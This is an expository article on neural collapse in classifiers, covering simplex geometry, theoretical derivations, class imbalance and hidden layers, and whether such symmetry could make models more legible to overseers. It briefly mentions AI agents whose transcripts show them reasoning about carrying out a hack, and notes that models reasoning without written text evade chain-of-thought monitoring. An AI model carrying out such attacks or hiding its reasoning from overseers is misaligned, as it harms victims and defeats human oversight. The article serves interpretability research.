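# Neural collapse and whether symmetric representations make AI models easier to inspect

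## Neural collapse, legibility and the argument that joins them

Neural collapse is a pattern in how neural networks that sort inputs into classes arrange those classes internally. Late in training, the network's internal vectors for all the examples of one class, such as photographs of cats, converge towards a single point, while the points for different classes spread out until each is equally far from every other. Papyan, Han and Donoho named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) and listed "better interpretability" among its benefits.

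If training leaves a model's representations in a simple, symmetric arrangement, it may also make the model's concepts easier to find. That would help people who hope to oversee AI systems by looking inside them, but the argument combines several claims that need separate evidence.

### Activations and class means

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, a layer outputs a vector of d numbers, called its activation, where d may be a few hundred or many thousand. An image classifier passes the pixels through successive layers to produce a final activation, h, then applies a linear rule to it. Each class c has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and the network outputs the class with the largest score $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$. The difficult part of recognising a cat has to happen before this step, because a linear rule can only divide the activation space with flat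 boundaries.

The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of the last-layer activations over all training examples in class c, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all classes. The difference $\mu_c - \mu_G$, called the centred class mean, gives the direction and distance of class c from the global mean.

Practitioners commonly keep training a classifier after it labels every training example correctly. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which can still fall at this point because it is lower for confident correct answers than for less confident ones. Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training. They found that networks developed the same arrangement during it in nearly every case they examined, even though countless others would fit the data equally well.

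### The four properties

They trained 480 networks, using three well-known image-recognition designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven standard datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet. Every class in a dataset had the same number of examples. They trained each design on each dataset at 25 learning rates, or ten for ImageNet, and kept the model with the lowest final test error from each of the 21 pairings. They counted the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9 per cent, or 99.6 for ImageNet, because several of the datasets contain wrong labels that can keep a network from reaching 100. Four things happened together during that phase.

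- NC1, variability collapse. The activations of each class converge to their class mean, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero. The measure was $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. Roughly, it gives the spread inside classes relative to the spread between them.
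- NC2, convergence to a simplex. The centred class means approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Papyan and colleagues tracked how much the lengths varied, how much the cosines varied, and how far the cosines lay on average from that target.
- NC3, self-duality. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, up to one common scale factor. Here the measure was the distance between the two sets of vectors after scaling both to the same overall size.
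- NC4, nearest class mean. The network's output becomes simply the class whose mean lies closest to h. The measure was the share of test images on which the network and this rule disagreed.

All of these quantities fell as training went on, and they kept falling well after the training error had vanished.

The four properties are less independent than the list suggests. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the first two hold exactly, then the best linear classifier on top of them must have the other two, both for squared-error loss and for the classifier that gradient descent approaches under the usual cross-entropy loss. The step to NC4 takes one line. Expand the squared distance from an activation to a class mean:

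$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle h-\mu_G,\ \mu_c-\mu_G\rangle + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product. Once $w_c$ points along $\mu_c-\mu_G$, the network's score amounts to this inner product.

Only the NC4 measurements used test images; the others describe activations on the training set. Establishing collapse also requires more than one number. A ratio of spreads shows that classes are compact, but *CÆNL* (2026) points out that it cannot verify the angles, the alignment of the weights or the nearest-mean rule.

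Papyan and colleagues measured two of the benefits, test accuracy and robustness, but reported no measurement of interpretability. Between the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose by a median of about 0.35 percentage points. It rose in 18 of the 21 pairings and fell in three, including a drop from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent for DenseNet on ImageNet. The networks also became harder to fool. On 100 test images per pairing, the smallest change to an image that changed the network's classification generally grew. Their case for interpretability rests on the geometry being simple, which is fair in one sense, because anyone can follow the rule "pick the nearest of C evenly spaced points". But that rule covers only the final step and doesn't explain how the network came to place an image near one point and not another.

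### The simplex, from three classes to a thousand

The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. It consists of C vectors of equal length, with cosine $-1/(C-1)$ between every pair. One way to construct it is to take C mutually perpendicular unit vectors, subtract their average from each, and rescale the results to unit length.

With three classes, the simplex fits in a plane. The vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and the cosine between any two is $-1/2$. They sum to zero, as the centred means of balanced classes must. For C classes, the inner product of one unit vector with the sum of all C is 1 from the vector itself plus $C-1$ copies of the common cosine. Since the sum is zero, the common cosine must be $-1/(C-1)$. No set of C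 unit vectors with equal pairwise cosines can have a lower common cosine, because their sum would then have a negative squared length.

With ten classes, the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is $-1/999$ and the angle is 90.06 degrees, so the vectors are almost orthogonal. Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of collapse, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the width of a large ResNet's last layer, already have cosines of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Simplex vectors differ from random ones in that every pair has the same cosine.

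A simplex of C vectors needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. When classes are more numerous than that, something else has to take its place, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, derived what it is in a simplified model of training: an arrangement that keeps the closest pair of classes as far apart as the space allows. The relevant quantity is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors in a set. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m at least d, the coherence cannot be lower than

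$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}},$$

and the sets that reach this floor are the equiangular tight frames. Such a set can exist only if m is at most $d(d+1)/2$. Putting $m=C$ and $d=C-1$ into the formula gives $1/(C-1)$, so the simplex is the member of the family with just one more vector than it has dimensions.

### What overseers want to read

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, defines an AI's legibility as the degree to which the people who study and build it "can understand how it represents concepts internally". Current models have low legibility by this definition. Safety teams rely mostly on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Levine gives the example of the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, where investigators worked from readable transcripts in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry out the hack.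 Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, and an overseer would then have to inspect their activations.

Most attempts to read activations start from the idea that concepts correspond to directions. A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which a human-understandable property varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally represent concepts this way. The hypothesis is loose, partly because "feature" is a broad term. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that some concepts form curved structures rather than single directions, and that a list of directions breaks these structures into fragments.

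A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading a model's activations, is a linear function fitted to activations with known labels so that it predicts the label. In Levine's example, the probe takes as input the activation at the last word of a phrase such as "The keys on the table ..." and predicts that the subject is plural if the resulting value exceeds a threshold. A probe that predicts well may still be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. To show that the model uses the direction the probe found, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by replacing that part of the activation with its value from another input, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

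However, a model seems to have many more concepts than dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that it stores them anyway, by giving m concepts overlapping directions in d dimensions, with m greater than d, and having only a few, k, active at once. Levine gives the example of five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first concept's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the excess is interference. If the two concepts are not neighbours, their directions are 144 degrees apart and the projection gives only 0.19, even though the first concept is fully active. The pentagon's coherence is 0.81, and lower coherence would make both errors smaller.

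Coherence measures the overlap between the worst pair of directions, even if their two concepts never occur together. Two directions with a large overlap do not interfere if no input activates both. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore multiply the cosine between two directions by how often both concepts are active together and by how strongly they are active when that happens.

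Probes need labels, and nobody has labels for concepts they have not thought of. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to do without. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations as combinations of directions from a learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero:

$$\min\ \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation, z the list of coefficients and λ the weight of the penalty. The resulting directions often make more sense to people than single neurons do. Levine asks whether they are features that the model uses or only a convenient coordinate system for describing its activations.

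Faithful recovery means finding the directions and strengths on which the model's own computation depends. This standard is demanding because a set of activations can be an exact sum of concept directions even when linear probes can't read off each concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes this as the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. Even when a concept can be read off, the model may not use it, which is why *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes recovery from causal use.

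### The argument in five premises

The overlaps in a simplex are equal and as small as possible. Small overlaps make concepts easy to read, which gives reason to hope that training that produces a simplex also makes a model legible. An argument for this has to show that the benefit extends to superposition, where there are many more concepts than the space has room for and several are active at once. The simplex involves only C classes, with exactly one applying to each input and enough room for all of them.

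Existing papers contain parts of the argument that links neural collapse to legibility. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that networks trained to classify recover the underlying variables of their data up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then separate those variables. This comes closest to the full argument, but it does not involve the simplex, and it requires every variable to matter for the training task. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, use the unconstrained features model from collapse theory, which treats activations as free variables and ignores the input. They infer from it that the concepts in their autoencoder should end up nearly uncorrelated. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic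 Interpretability of Neural Networks*, take collapse as the geometric goal of a texture classifier, but their network is readable because its starting weights implement a known algorithm.

Taş and Wagner (2024) make the most direct link in *Words in Motion*, which uses neural collapse "as a metric of interpretability" for models that forecast traffic. They trained linear probes for speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user, found high accuracy, and concluded that the models had probably collapsed towards these features. Their own measurements make that doubtful, because the ratio of within-class variance to the distance between classes was 0.95 on one dataset and 2.46 on another, and full collapse would give zero. High probe accuracy requires only that the classes be separable, which is a much weaker condition than collapse.

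Others think collapse does harm. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that explain a decision by matching parts of an image to stored examples. They argue that collapse drives all the stored examples for a class towards the same vector, so an explanation meant to cite several distinct parts cites one part several times.

No one has established the whole argument. It is a hypothesis that combines collapse theory, compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) and interpretability research. It depends on all five of these premises.

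1. Training produces the symmetry. The 2020 experiments support this for image classifiers with balanced classes. Expecting it elsewhere takes a reason why training on labels should favour a simplex.
2. The symmetry reaches the layers and models that matter. Overseers care most about the intermediate layers of large language models, where the "classes" are the possible next words. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for collapse, and ordinary text offers neither: some words are vastly more common than others, and the same opening can continue in many ways.
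3. The content that overseers need survives it. Under perfect collapse, two photographs of cats have identical activations whatever else they show, and cats are exactly as far from dogs as from trucks. The more complete the collapse, the less there is left to read besides the label.
4. Symmetric geometry permits faithful recovery. Even spacing has to help people find the directions and strengths that the model uses, with several concepts active at once. Easier prediction of the training labels would not be enough.
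5. Developers can encourage the symmetry at an acceptable cost. Someone has to be able to induce it during training without giving up much performance, and without merely moving the interesting content to where no probe is looking.

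## Why training on labels produces a simplex

People who train classifiers supply labels, a loss and usually a penalty on large weights. A simplex emerges even though nobody specifies it. Theorists explain this with a simplified problem that they can solve exactly. The solution shows which parts of training the symmetry depends on, and what replaces the simplex when one of them is missing.

### The unconstrained features model

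In a real network, the last-layer activation of a photograph depends on its pixels and on the weights of every earlier layer. The unconstrained features model ignores this dependence and treats the activation of each training example as a free vector that the optimiser may place anywhere in d-dimensional space. The justification is that large networks have enough parameters to map their training examples to almost any point in that space.

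Suppose there are C classes with n examples each, so N = nC examples in all. The activations form the columns of a matrix H, and the classifier's weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W. The product Z = WH then contains the logits, which are the scores of every class for every example. (The constants $b_c$ make no difference here.) For an example with logits z and label y, the cross-entropy loss is

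$$\ell(z,y) = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}},$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right class. The whole training problem is

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(Wh_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W\|^2+\|H\|^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty on W is ordinary weight decay. The penalty on H needs justifying, because practitioners rarely penalise activations. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, point out that weight decay also acts on the earlier layers, and that small weights with bounded inputs can only produce small activations. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, cap the average squared length of the weights and activations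 instead of penalising it. They derive the cap on activations by assuming that the activations a network can reach with limited weights roughly fill an ellipsoid, and they concede that this derivation "lacks rigor". Both groups proved that with balanced classes and enough dimensions, every global minimum is a fully collapsed simplex.

### From the loss to the simplex

Zhu and colleagues proved their theorem by finding a lower bound on the loss and working out when a solution attains it. A symmetry argument makes it easier to see where the simplex comes from.

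The loss depends on W and H only through their product Z, so the first task is to find the smallest penalty that can produce a given Z. For single numbers with z = wh, the penalty $\tfrac12(w^2+h^2)$ is never less than |z|, and it equals |z| when w and h have the same size. The same holds for matrices, with the nuclear norm in place of |z|:

$$\|Z\|_* = \min_{WH=Z}\ \tfrac12\left(\|W\|^2+\|H\|^2\right).$$

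The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular axes. If d is large enough, the training problem therefore becomes

$$\min_{Z}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(z_i, y_i) + \lambda\|Z\|_*.$$

This problem is convex, unlike the original. A convex function's value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points.

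Suppose Z is a minimiser. Swapping two labels, say "cat" and "dog", exchanges two rows of Z and two equally large blocks of columns. The loss adds up the same terms in a different order, and reordering rows or columns does not change the nuclear norm, so the relabelled matrix is also a minimiser. By convexity, so is the average of the matrices from all C! relabellings. The same argument allows averaging over the examples within each class. After both kinds of averaging, each entry of the matrix is a if its row matches the example's class and b otherwise.

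Cross-entropy depends only on the gap $t = a - b$. The singular values of this matrix are $t\sqrt n$, repeated $C - 1$ times, and $|a+(C-1)b|\sqrt n$, which occurs once. The last singular value adds to the penalty without lowering the cross-entropy, so it must be zero at the minimum, which gives $a = t(1-1/C)$ and $b = -t/C$.

The minimiser is unique. Subtracting the mean of each column of Z from that column's entries does not change the loss, and it lowers the nuclear norm unless the means are already zero. Every minimiser therefore has columns that sum to zero. Cross-entropy is strictly convex on the set of such matrices, so only one of them can be a minimiser.

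The last step is to split Z back into W and H. The pairs that attain the nuclear norm divide each singular value evenly between the two matrices and are unique up to a rotation applied to both. The inner products of the weight vectors are therefore proportional to $1-1/C$ for a vector with itself and to $-1/C$ for two different vectors. Dividing the second by the first gives a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between different weight vectors. All examples in a class have the same activation, which is a positive multiple of the class's weight vector. The split needs one dimension for each non-zero singular value, so d must be at least C − 1.

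With three classes and one example of each, the optimal logits are

$$Z=\frac t3\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm is 2t, so the problem is to choose the t that minimises $\log(1+2e^{-t})+2\lambda t$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/(e^t+2)=\lambda$, where the left-hand side is the probability that the classifier assigns to each wrong class. With λ = 0.01, the classifier assigns the right class a probability of 98 per cent, and t is about 4.58. The three activations then have length 1.75 and point 120 degrees apart. If λ is 1/3 or more, the minimum is at t = 0 and every vector is zero.

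Unequal gaps between the right class's logit and the others give a higher loss than equal gaps with the same total. Suppose there are three classes, and the right class's logit exceeds the other two by 5 and 1. The loss is then 0.32. If both gaps are 3, the loss is 0.09, because widening the narrow gap lowers the loss by much more than narrowing the wide gap raises it.

### What the symmetry depends on

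The derivation used the labels only to specify which row of Z should be largest. These one-hot labels treat all the wrong classes alike and don't indicate that a cat resembles a dog more than a truck, so the simplex spaces all the classes equally. The derivation didn't use the images, and collapse still occurred when Zhu and colleagues trained networks on random labels. Labels that spread probability unevenly over several answers, as in next-word prediction, would break the symmetry.

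Fang and colleagues proved that training without cross-entropy can lead to the same simplex. They used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the activations of examples with the same label and pushes the others apart. Capping the squared length of the activations matters more than the choice of loss. Fang and colleagues also showed that collapse does not emerge if the cap uses a sum of absolute values, or any power other than the square. Unlike these measures, squared length is the same in every direction.

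The argument also works only when the classes are the same size. Swapping a class of 50 examples with a class of 5 changes the problem, so we can average only over swaps between classes of equal size. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens in the limit as λ goes to zero. Up to a common scale, the best logits are still $1-1/C$ for the right class and $-1/C$ for each wrong one, whatever the imbalance. But Z now contains more copies of some columns than of others, so its singular values differ and W and H no longer form a simplex. The paper calls the new arrangement, in which all the activations of a class still coincide, simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI).

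With four classes, two with 50 examples and two with 5, the singular values of Z are 7.07, 5.24 and 2.24, whereas balanced classes would give three equal values. By Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formulas for SELI, the weight vectors of the two common classes are 117 degrees apart and those of the two rare classes are 85 degrees apart, compared with 109.5 degrees for every pair in a balanced simplex. The common classes' weight vectors are also 1.41 times as long as the rare ones, while their activations are 0.66 times as long. The penalty includes every activation, so a class with many examples gets a smaller penalty from short activations and one long weight vector.

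Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on imbalanced versions of three image datasets and found that the learned geometry approached SELI much faster than it approached a simplex. The fit got worse as the imbalance grew. According to their theory, this may be because no fixed positive penalty strength λ gives SELI exactly when classes are imbalanced, whereas with balanced classes the optimum has the same shape at every λ that does not shrink it to zero.

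Stronger regularisation can erase the difference between rare classes altogether. Fang and colleagues discovered this by solving their model numerically. Once the ratio of class sizes passed a finite threshold, the weight vectors of all the rare classes merged into one, an effect they call minority collapse. Their theorem covers only the limit of an infinite ratio, but in the penalised problem above the threshold takes a few lines to find. Suppose all the rare classes have m examples each and share one weight vector. Pulling them apart slightly raises the nuclear norm by some small amount ε and the penalty by λε. The loss falls by $\varepsilon\sqrt m/N$. Separation is therefore worthwhile only if

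$$\sqrt m > \lambda N.$$

In the four-class example, N is 110, so the two rare classes merge when λ reaches 0.020 and the two common ones merge when it reaches 0.064. For small enough λ, no class disappears at any finite ratio, which agrees with what Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved.

Minority collapse also occurs in real networks. Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet models on two ten-class image datasets, keeping three, five or seven classes at full size and shrinking the rest. When the ratio of large to small class sizes was high enough, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors went to zero. Such a network cannot tell the rare classes apart even on the training examples, so it never enters the terminal phase. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the geometry of classification for oversight, because the categories an overseer most wants to find, such as deception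 or sabotage, may well be rare in the training data.

### More classes than dimensions

When C is larger than d + 1, a simplex no longer fits. The convex problem stops being a faithful substitute too, because WH can have at most d non-zero singular values and the set of such matrices is not convex. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) approaches this case by fixing every weight vector and activation at unit length and dividing the logits by a constant τ, called the temperature. As τ goes to zero, only the narrowest gap between a right and a wrong logit affects the optimum. The best weight vectors then form what the paper calls a softmax code, an arrangement that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

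$$\min_{c}\ \mathrm{dist}\left(w_c,\ \mathrm{conv}\{w_{c'} : c'\neq c\}\right).$$

Here conv stands for the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the other vectors. Each class's vector should be separated from this whole region, not just from its nearest neighbour.

In two dimensions, the solutions are regular polygons. The distance from a corner to the convex hull of the other corners is 1.5 for a triangle, 1 for a square and 0.69 for the pentagon that Levine uses to illustrate superposition.

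*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem in higher dimensions for C between d + 2 and 2d. The greatest possible distance is 1 throughout this range, and an arrangement attains it if and only if no two of its vectors form an acute angle. Each activation again equals its class's weight vector. For five classes in three dimensions, one solution has three vectors forming a triangle around the equator and one vector pointing to each pole. The vectors are no longer equally spaced, since the angles are 120 degrees between vectors in the triangle, 90 degrees between those vectors and the poles, and 180 degrees between the two poles.

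The solution is also not always unique. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors perpendicular to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. Among all softmax codes of this size, the tetrahedron and pair have the lowest cross-entropy when the temperature is low enough, and the two triangles have the lowest when it is high enough.

These arrangements can score badly on coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors. With six classes in three dimensions, the class vectors point both ways along three perpendicular axes. Opposite vectors have a cosine of −1, so the coherence is 1, the worst possible value. Six lines through the opposite corners of an icosahedron form an equiangular tight frame with a coherence of 0.45. The axes are still better for a classifier, because exactly one class applies at a time and the class in the opposite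 direction gets the lowest possible score. In superposition, two active concepts with opposite directions and equal strength would cancel, and the activation would show neither.

Gao and colleagues blur this difference. They define their optimal frames by absolute cosines, but the quantity minimised in their theorem about training is the largest signed cosine. The two criteria agree for the simplex of d + 1 vectors but can differ sharply for more vectors. This gives us less reason to expect that training on labels alone will produce the low-coherence directions that make superposed concepts easy to read.

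Gao and colleagues also found that networks with rotated frames, or with classes assigned to different vectors of the same frame, generalised very differently even though they performed equally well in training. The unconstrained features model cannot explain the effect of rotation, since all rotations have the same loss.

The solutions for C above 2d are mostly unknown. Language models fall in this range because they have far more possible next words than dimensions. Alcala and colleagues cite a result showing that, for fixed d, the vectors spread uniformly over the sphere as C grows without bound.

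### Whether training gets there

Proving which arrangement is best does not prove that gradient descent finds it. The problem is not convex in W and H, so an optimiser could in principle get stuck. Zhu and colleagues proved that there are no bad local minima when the classes are balanced and d is greater than C. Every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle where the loss curves downwards in some direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points. The result does not depend on a particular optimiser. They also trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with three quite different optimisers, and all three led to collapse.

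Their theorem requires the penalty. Without it, cross-entropy has no finite minimum, because scaling up all the logits of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, and earlier work had left open whether the direction in which they grow might be a saddle rather than the simplex. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, settled the question for a special starting point. They initialize W and H so that the singular vectors of the logits are the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s with perpendicular columns. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, preserves these singular vectors, so only the C − 1 singular values change during training.

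Write $\hat a_i$ for the share of the i-th singular value in their total. Collapse means that all the shares are equal, and Garrod and colleagues proved that the quantity

$$\frac1{C-1}\sum_{i=1}^{C-1}\log\frac{1}{(C-1)\,\hat a_i}$$

falls throughout training and reaches zero in the limit. The proof covers the unconstrained features model with balanced classes, a number of classes that is a power of two, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

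Training can move away from the simplex before converging to it. In one simulation with eight classes, and therefore seven singular values, Garrod and colleagues started four of the values at 1 and three at 0.001. The squared distance from equal shares dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run, although by the theorem it must eventually vanish. Such runs can stay near a saddle point for a very long time because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the logits grow.

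Ordinary training starts from small random weights, which seems to keep it away from those regions. When all the logits are close to zero, the classifier gives every class a probability of about 1/C. The gradient with respect to an example's logits is then approximately, up to sign, its one-hot label with 1/C subtracted from every entry, and this vector is a corner of a simplex. Garrod and colleagues showed that with small enough initial weights and a wide enough layer, this early phase brings the logits close to a simplex before more complicated dynamics begin.

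None of these results involves an actual input. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof for a whole network trained from its inputs by gradient descent. The proof needs strong assumptions. The loss is squared error, and the network ends in at least two linear layers. The first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000, and the widths never increase from the second layer on. The activation functions are smooth, and the starting weights satisfy a special condition, which can be met by making them small in the second layer and large in the others.

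Under these assumptions, training first fits the labels. Weight decay then gradually balances neighbouring linear layers, so that $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$ comes close to $W_\ell W_\ell^\top$. If two cat images have the same output but different activations just before the last layer, the difference must lie in directions that the last layer maps to zero. Because the layers are balanced, the layer before it produces almost nothing in those directions, so the two activations must be nearly equal, which establishes variability collapse (NC1).

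Proving that the classes are separated by equal angles requires stronger assumptions. Jacot and colleagues prove it for solutions that are nearly optimal, or that fit the data closely and remain stable at a large learning rate, and the result becomes exact only as the number of final linear layers grows. The relevant measure is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. If L balanced linear layers together have condition number κ, the last one has $\kappa^{1/L}$. For example, if six layers have a combined condition number of 64, the last has a condition number of 2. A condition number of 1 would make the class means perpendicular and equally long, and subtracting their average would turn them into a simplex. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the class means became more even as they added linear layers, while variability collapse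 hardly depended on the number of layers. A standard classifier ends in a single linear layer, so the proof covers its equal angles least well.

The same analysis suggests why collapse comes late. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, built on the work of Jacot and colleagues, with the same kinds of assumptions, to separate two timescales. With learning rate η and small target errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the numbers of steps that suffice are of order

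$$\tau_{\text{fit}}\sim\frac1\eta\log\frac1{\varepsilon_1},\qquad \tau_{\text{collapse}}\sim\frac1{\lambda\eta}\log\frac1{\varepsilon_2}.$$

Cutting the weight decay λ to a tenth leaves the first time limit unchanged and makes the second ten times as long. The theorem guarantees an outcome within each limit but does not rule out collapse happening sooner.

Sakamoto and Sato's experiments do show the delay. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST with starting weights eight times their usual size, a known way to cause grokking. The spread of activations within each class fell when test accuracy rose, long after training accuracy had levelled off. Both changes came earlier with stronger weight decay. A developer who stops training as soon as the network fits its training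 labels may therefore stop well before the simplex has formed.

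## How far the symmetry extends into hidden layers

The simplex derivation covers only the last layer of activations, but overseers often read middle layers, which may retain more meaning. In image classifiers, examples of the same class usually cluster well before the last layer. Equal spacing between classes appears less reliably in earlier layers, and theorists disagree about whether it should appear there at all.

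### Layer-by-layer measurements

The easiest property to test in a hidden layer is the nearest-mean rule (NC4), applied to that layer's own class means. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which this rule mislabels no more than a chosen share ε of the training examples. They trained networks of many depths on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In CIFAR-10 networks with at least eight hidden layers, the rule classified the training images almost perfectly from the eighth layer onwards. Making the network deeper hardly changed where this began, so the extra layers mostly added to those in which the classes were already separate.

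A network apparently needs more layers to separate the classes if it also has to memorise mislabelled examples. In a ten-layer MNIST network, with ε at 1 per cent, the effective depth was 5 when all the labels were correct and 10 when 2 per cent of them were random.

The nearest-mean rule is a weak test of collapse, because it can succeed even when classes are broad and unevenly spaced. Parker, Onal and colleagues therefore measured the properties of collapse separately in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023). They trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG and a ResNet on five image datasets with squared-error loss, then recorded every layer's activations on the training images. They used much the same measures of NC1, NC2 and NC4 as the original 2020 study, and left out NC3 because they considered it uninformative in hidden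 layers.

The spread within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept approaching those of a simplex through the whole network. The lengths of the means also became more equal, though less consistently. Disagreement between the nearest-mean rule and the full network levelled off later than the spread did, probably because the growing separation between classes also helps the rule.

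Task difficulty also mattered. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the disagreement reached zero in fairly shallow layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached zero only in the final layers, and training did not noticeably reduce the spread within classes. Parker and colleagues do not explain this exception, which deserves some weight because CIFAR-100 was the hardest of their five tasks and large models face much harder ones. Parker's group also measured only training images. Galanti and colleagues applied the nearest-mean rule to test images and found that it became more accurate there too as they made the networks deeper.

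Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, also found that variation within classes shrinks relative to variation between classes as activations move through a network. In the top layers, where differences between classes dominate, they found that the class means span nearly the same subspace as the leading singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix. This is a looser, hidden-layer version of the alignment in NC3.

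The size of the starting weights may determine whether equal spacing appears in hidden layers. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, trained networks from small starting weights. Classes became more compact from layer to layer, but they moved much closer to equal spacing only in the last layer. They attribute the difference from the two 2023 studies to the larger starting weights in those studies.

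### Why depth can favour fewer dimensions

Theorists study hidden layers with a deep version of the unconstrained features model. It treats the activations of one hidden layer as free variables and keeps the weight layers that follow, with a penalty on every matrix. Earlier proofs showed that collapse in all these layers is optimal if there are only two classes or only two weight layers. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that collapse is not optimal beyond those cases, because solutions that use fewer dimensions have a lower loss.

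A small example shows how this can happen. Take four classes with one example each, and leave out the non-linear steps between layers, so that the logit matrix Z is a product of L weight matrices and one matrix of activations. Require the right class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least 1. Which matrices achieve this with the smallest sum of squared entries? Two candidates are

$$Z_{\text{simplex}}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1&-1\\-1&3&-1&-1\\-1&-1&3&-1\\-1&-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z_{\text{square}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

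The simplex puts the classes at the corners of a tetrahedron. It needs three dimensions, and its non-zero singular values are 1, 1 and 1. The square puts them at the corners of a square in a plane, so it has only two non-zero singular values, both equal to 2. The cheapest way to build a singular value s out of L + 1 matrices is to give each matrix an equal factor, $s^{1/(L+1)}$. The sum of squared entries over all the matrices is then

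$$(L+1)\sum_i s_i^{2/(L+1)}.$$

| Weight layers (L) | Cost of the simplex | Cost of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.52 |
| 3 | 12 | 11.31 |
| 9 | 30 | 22.97 |

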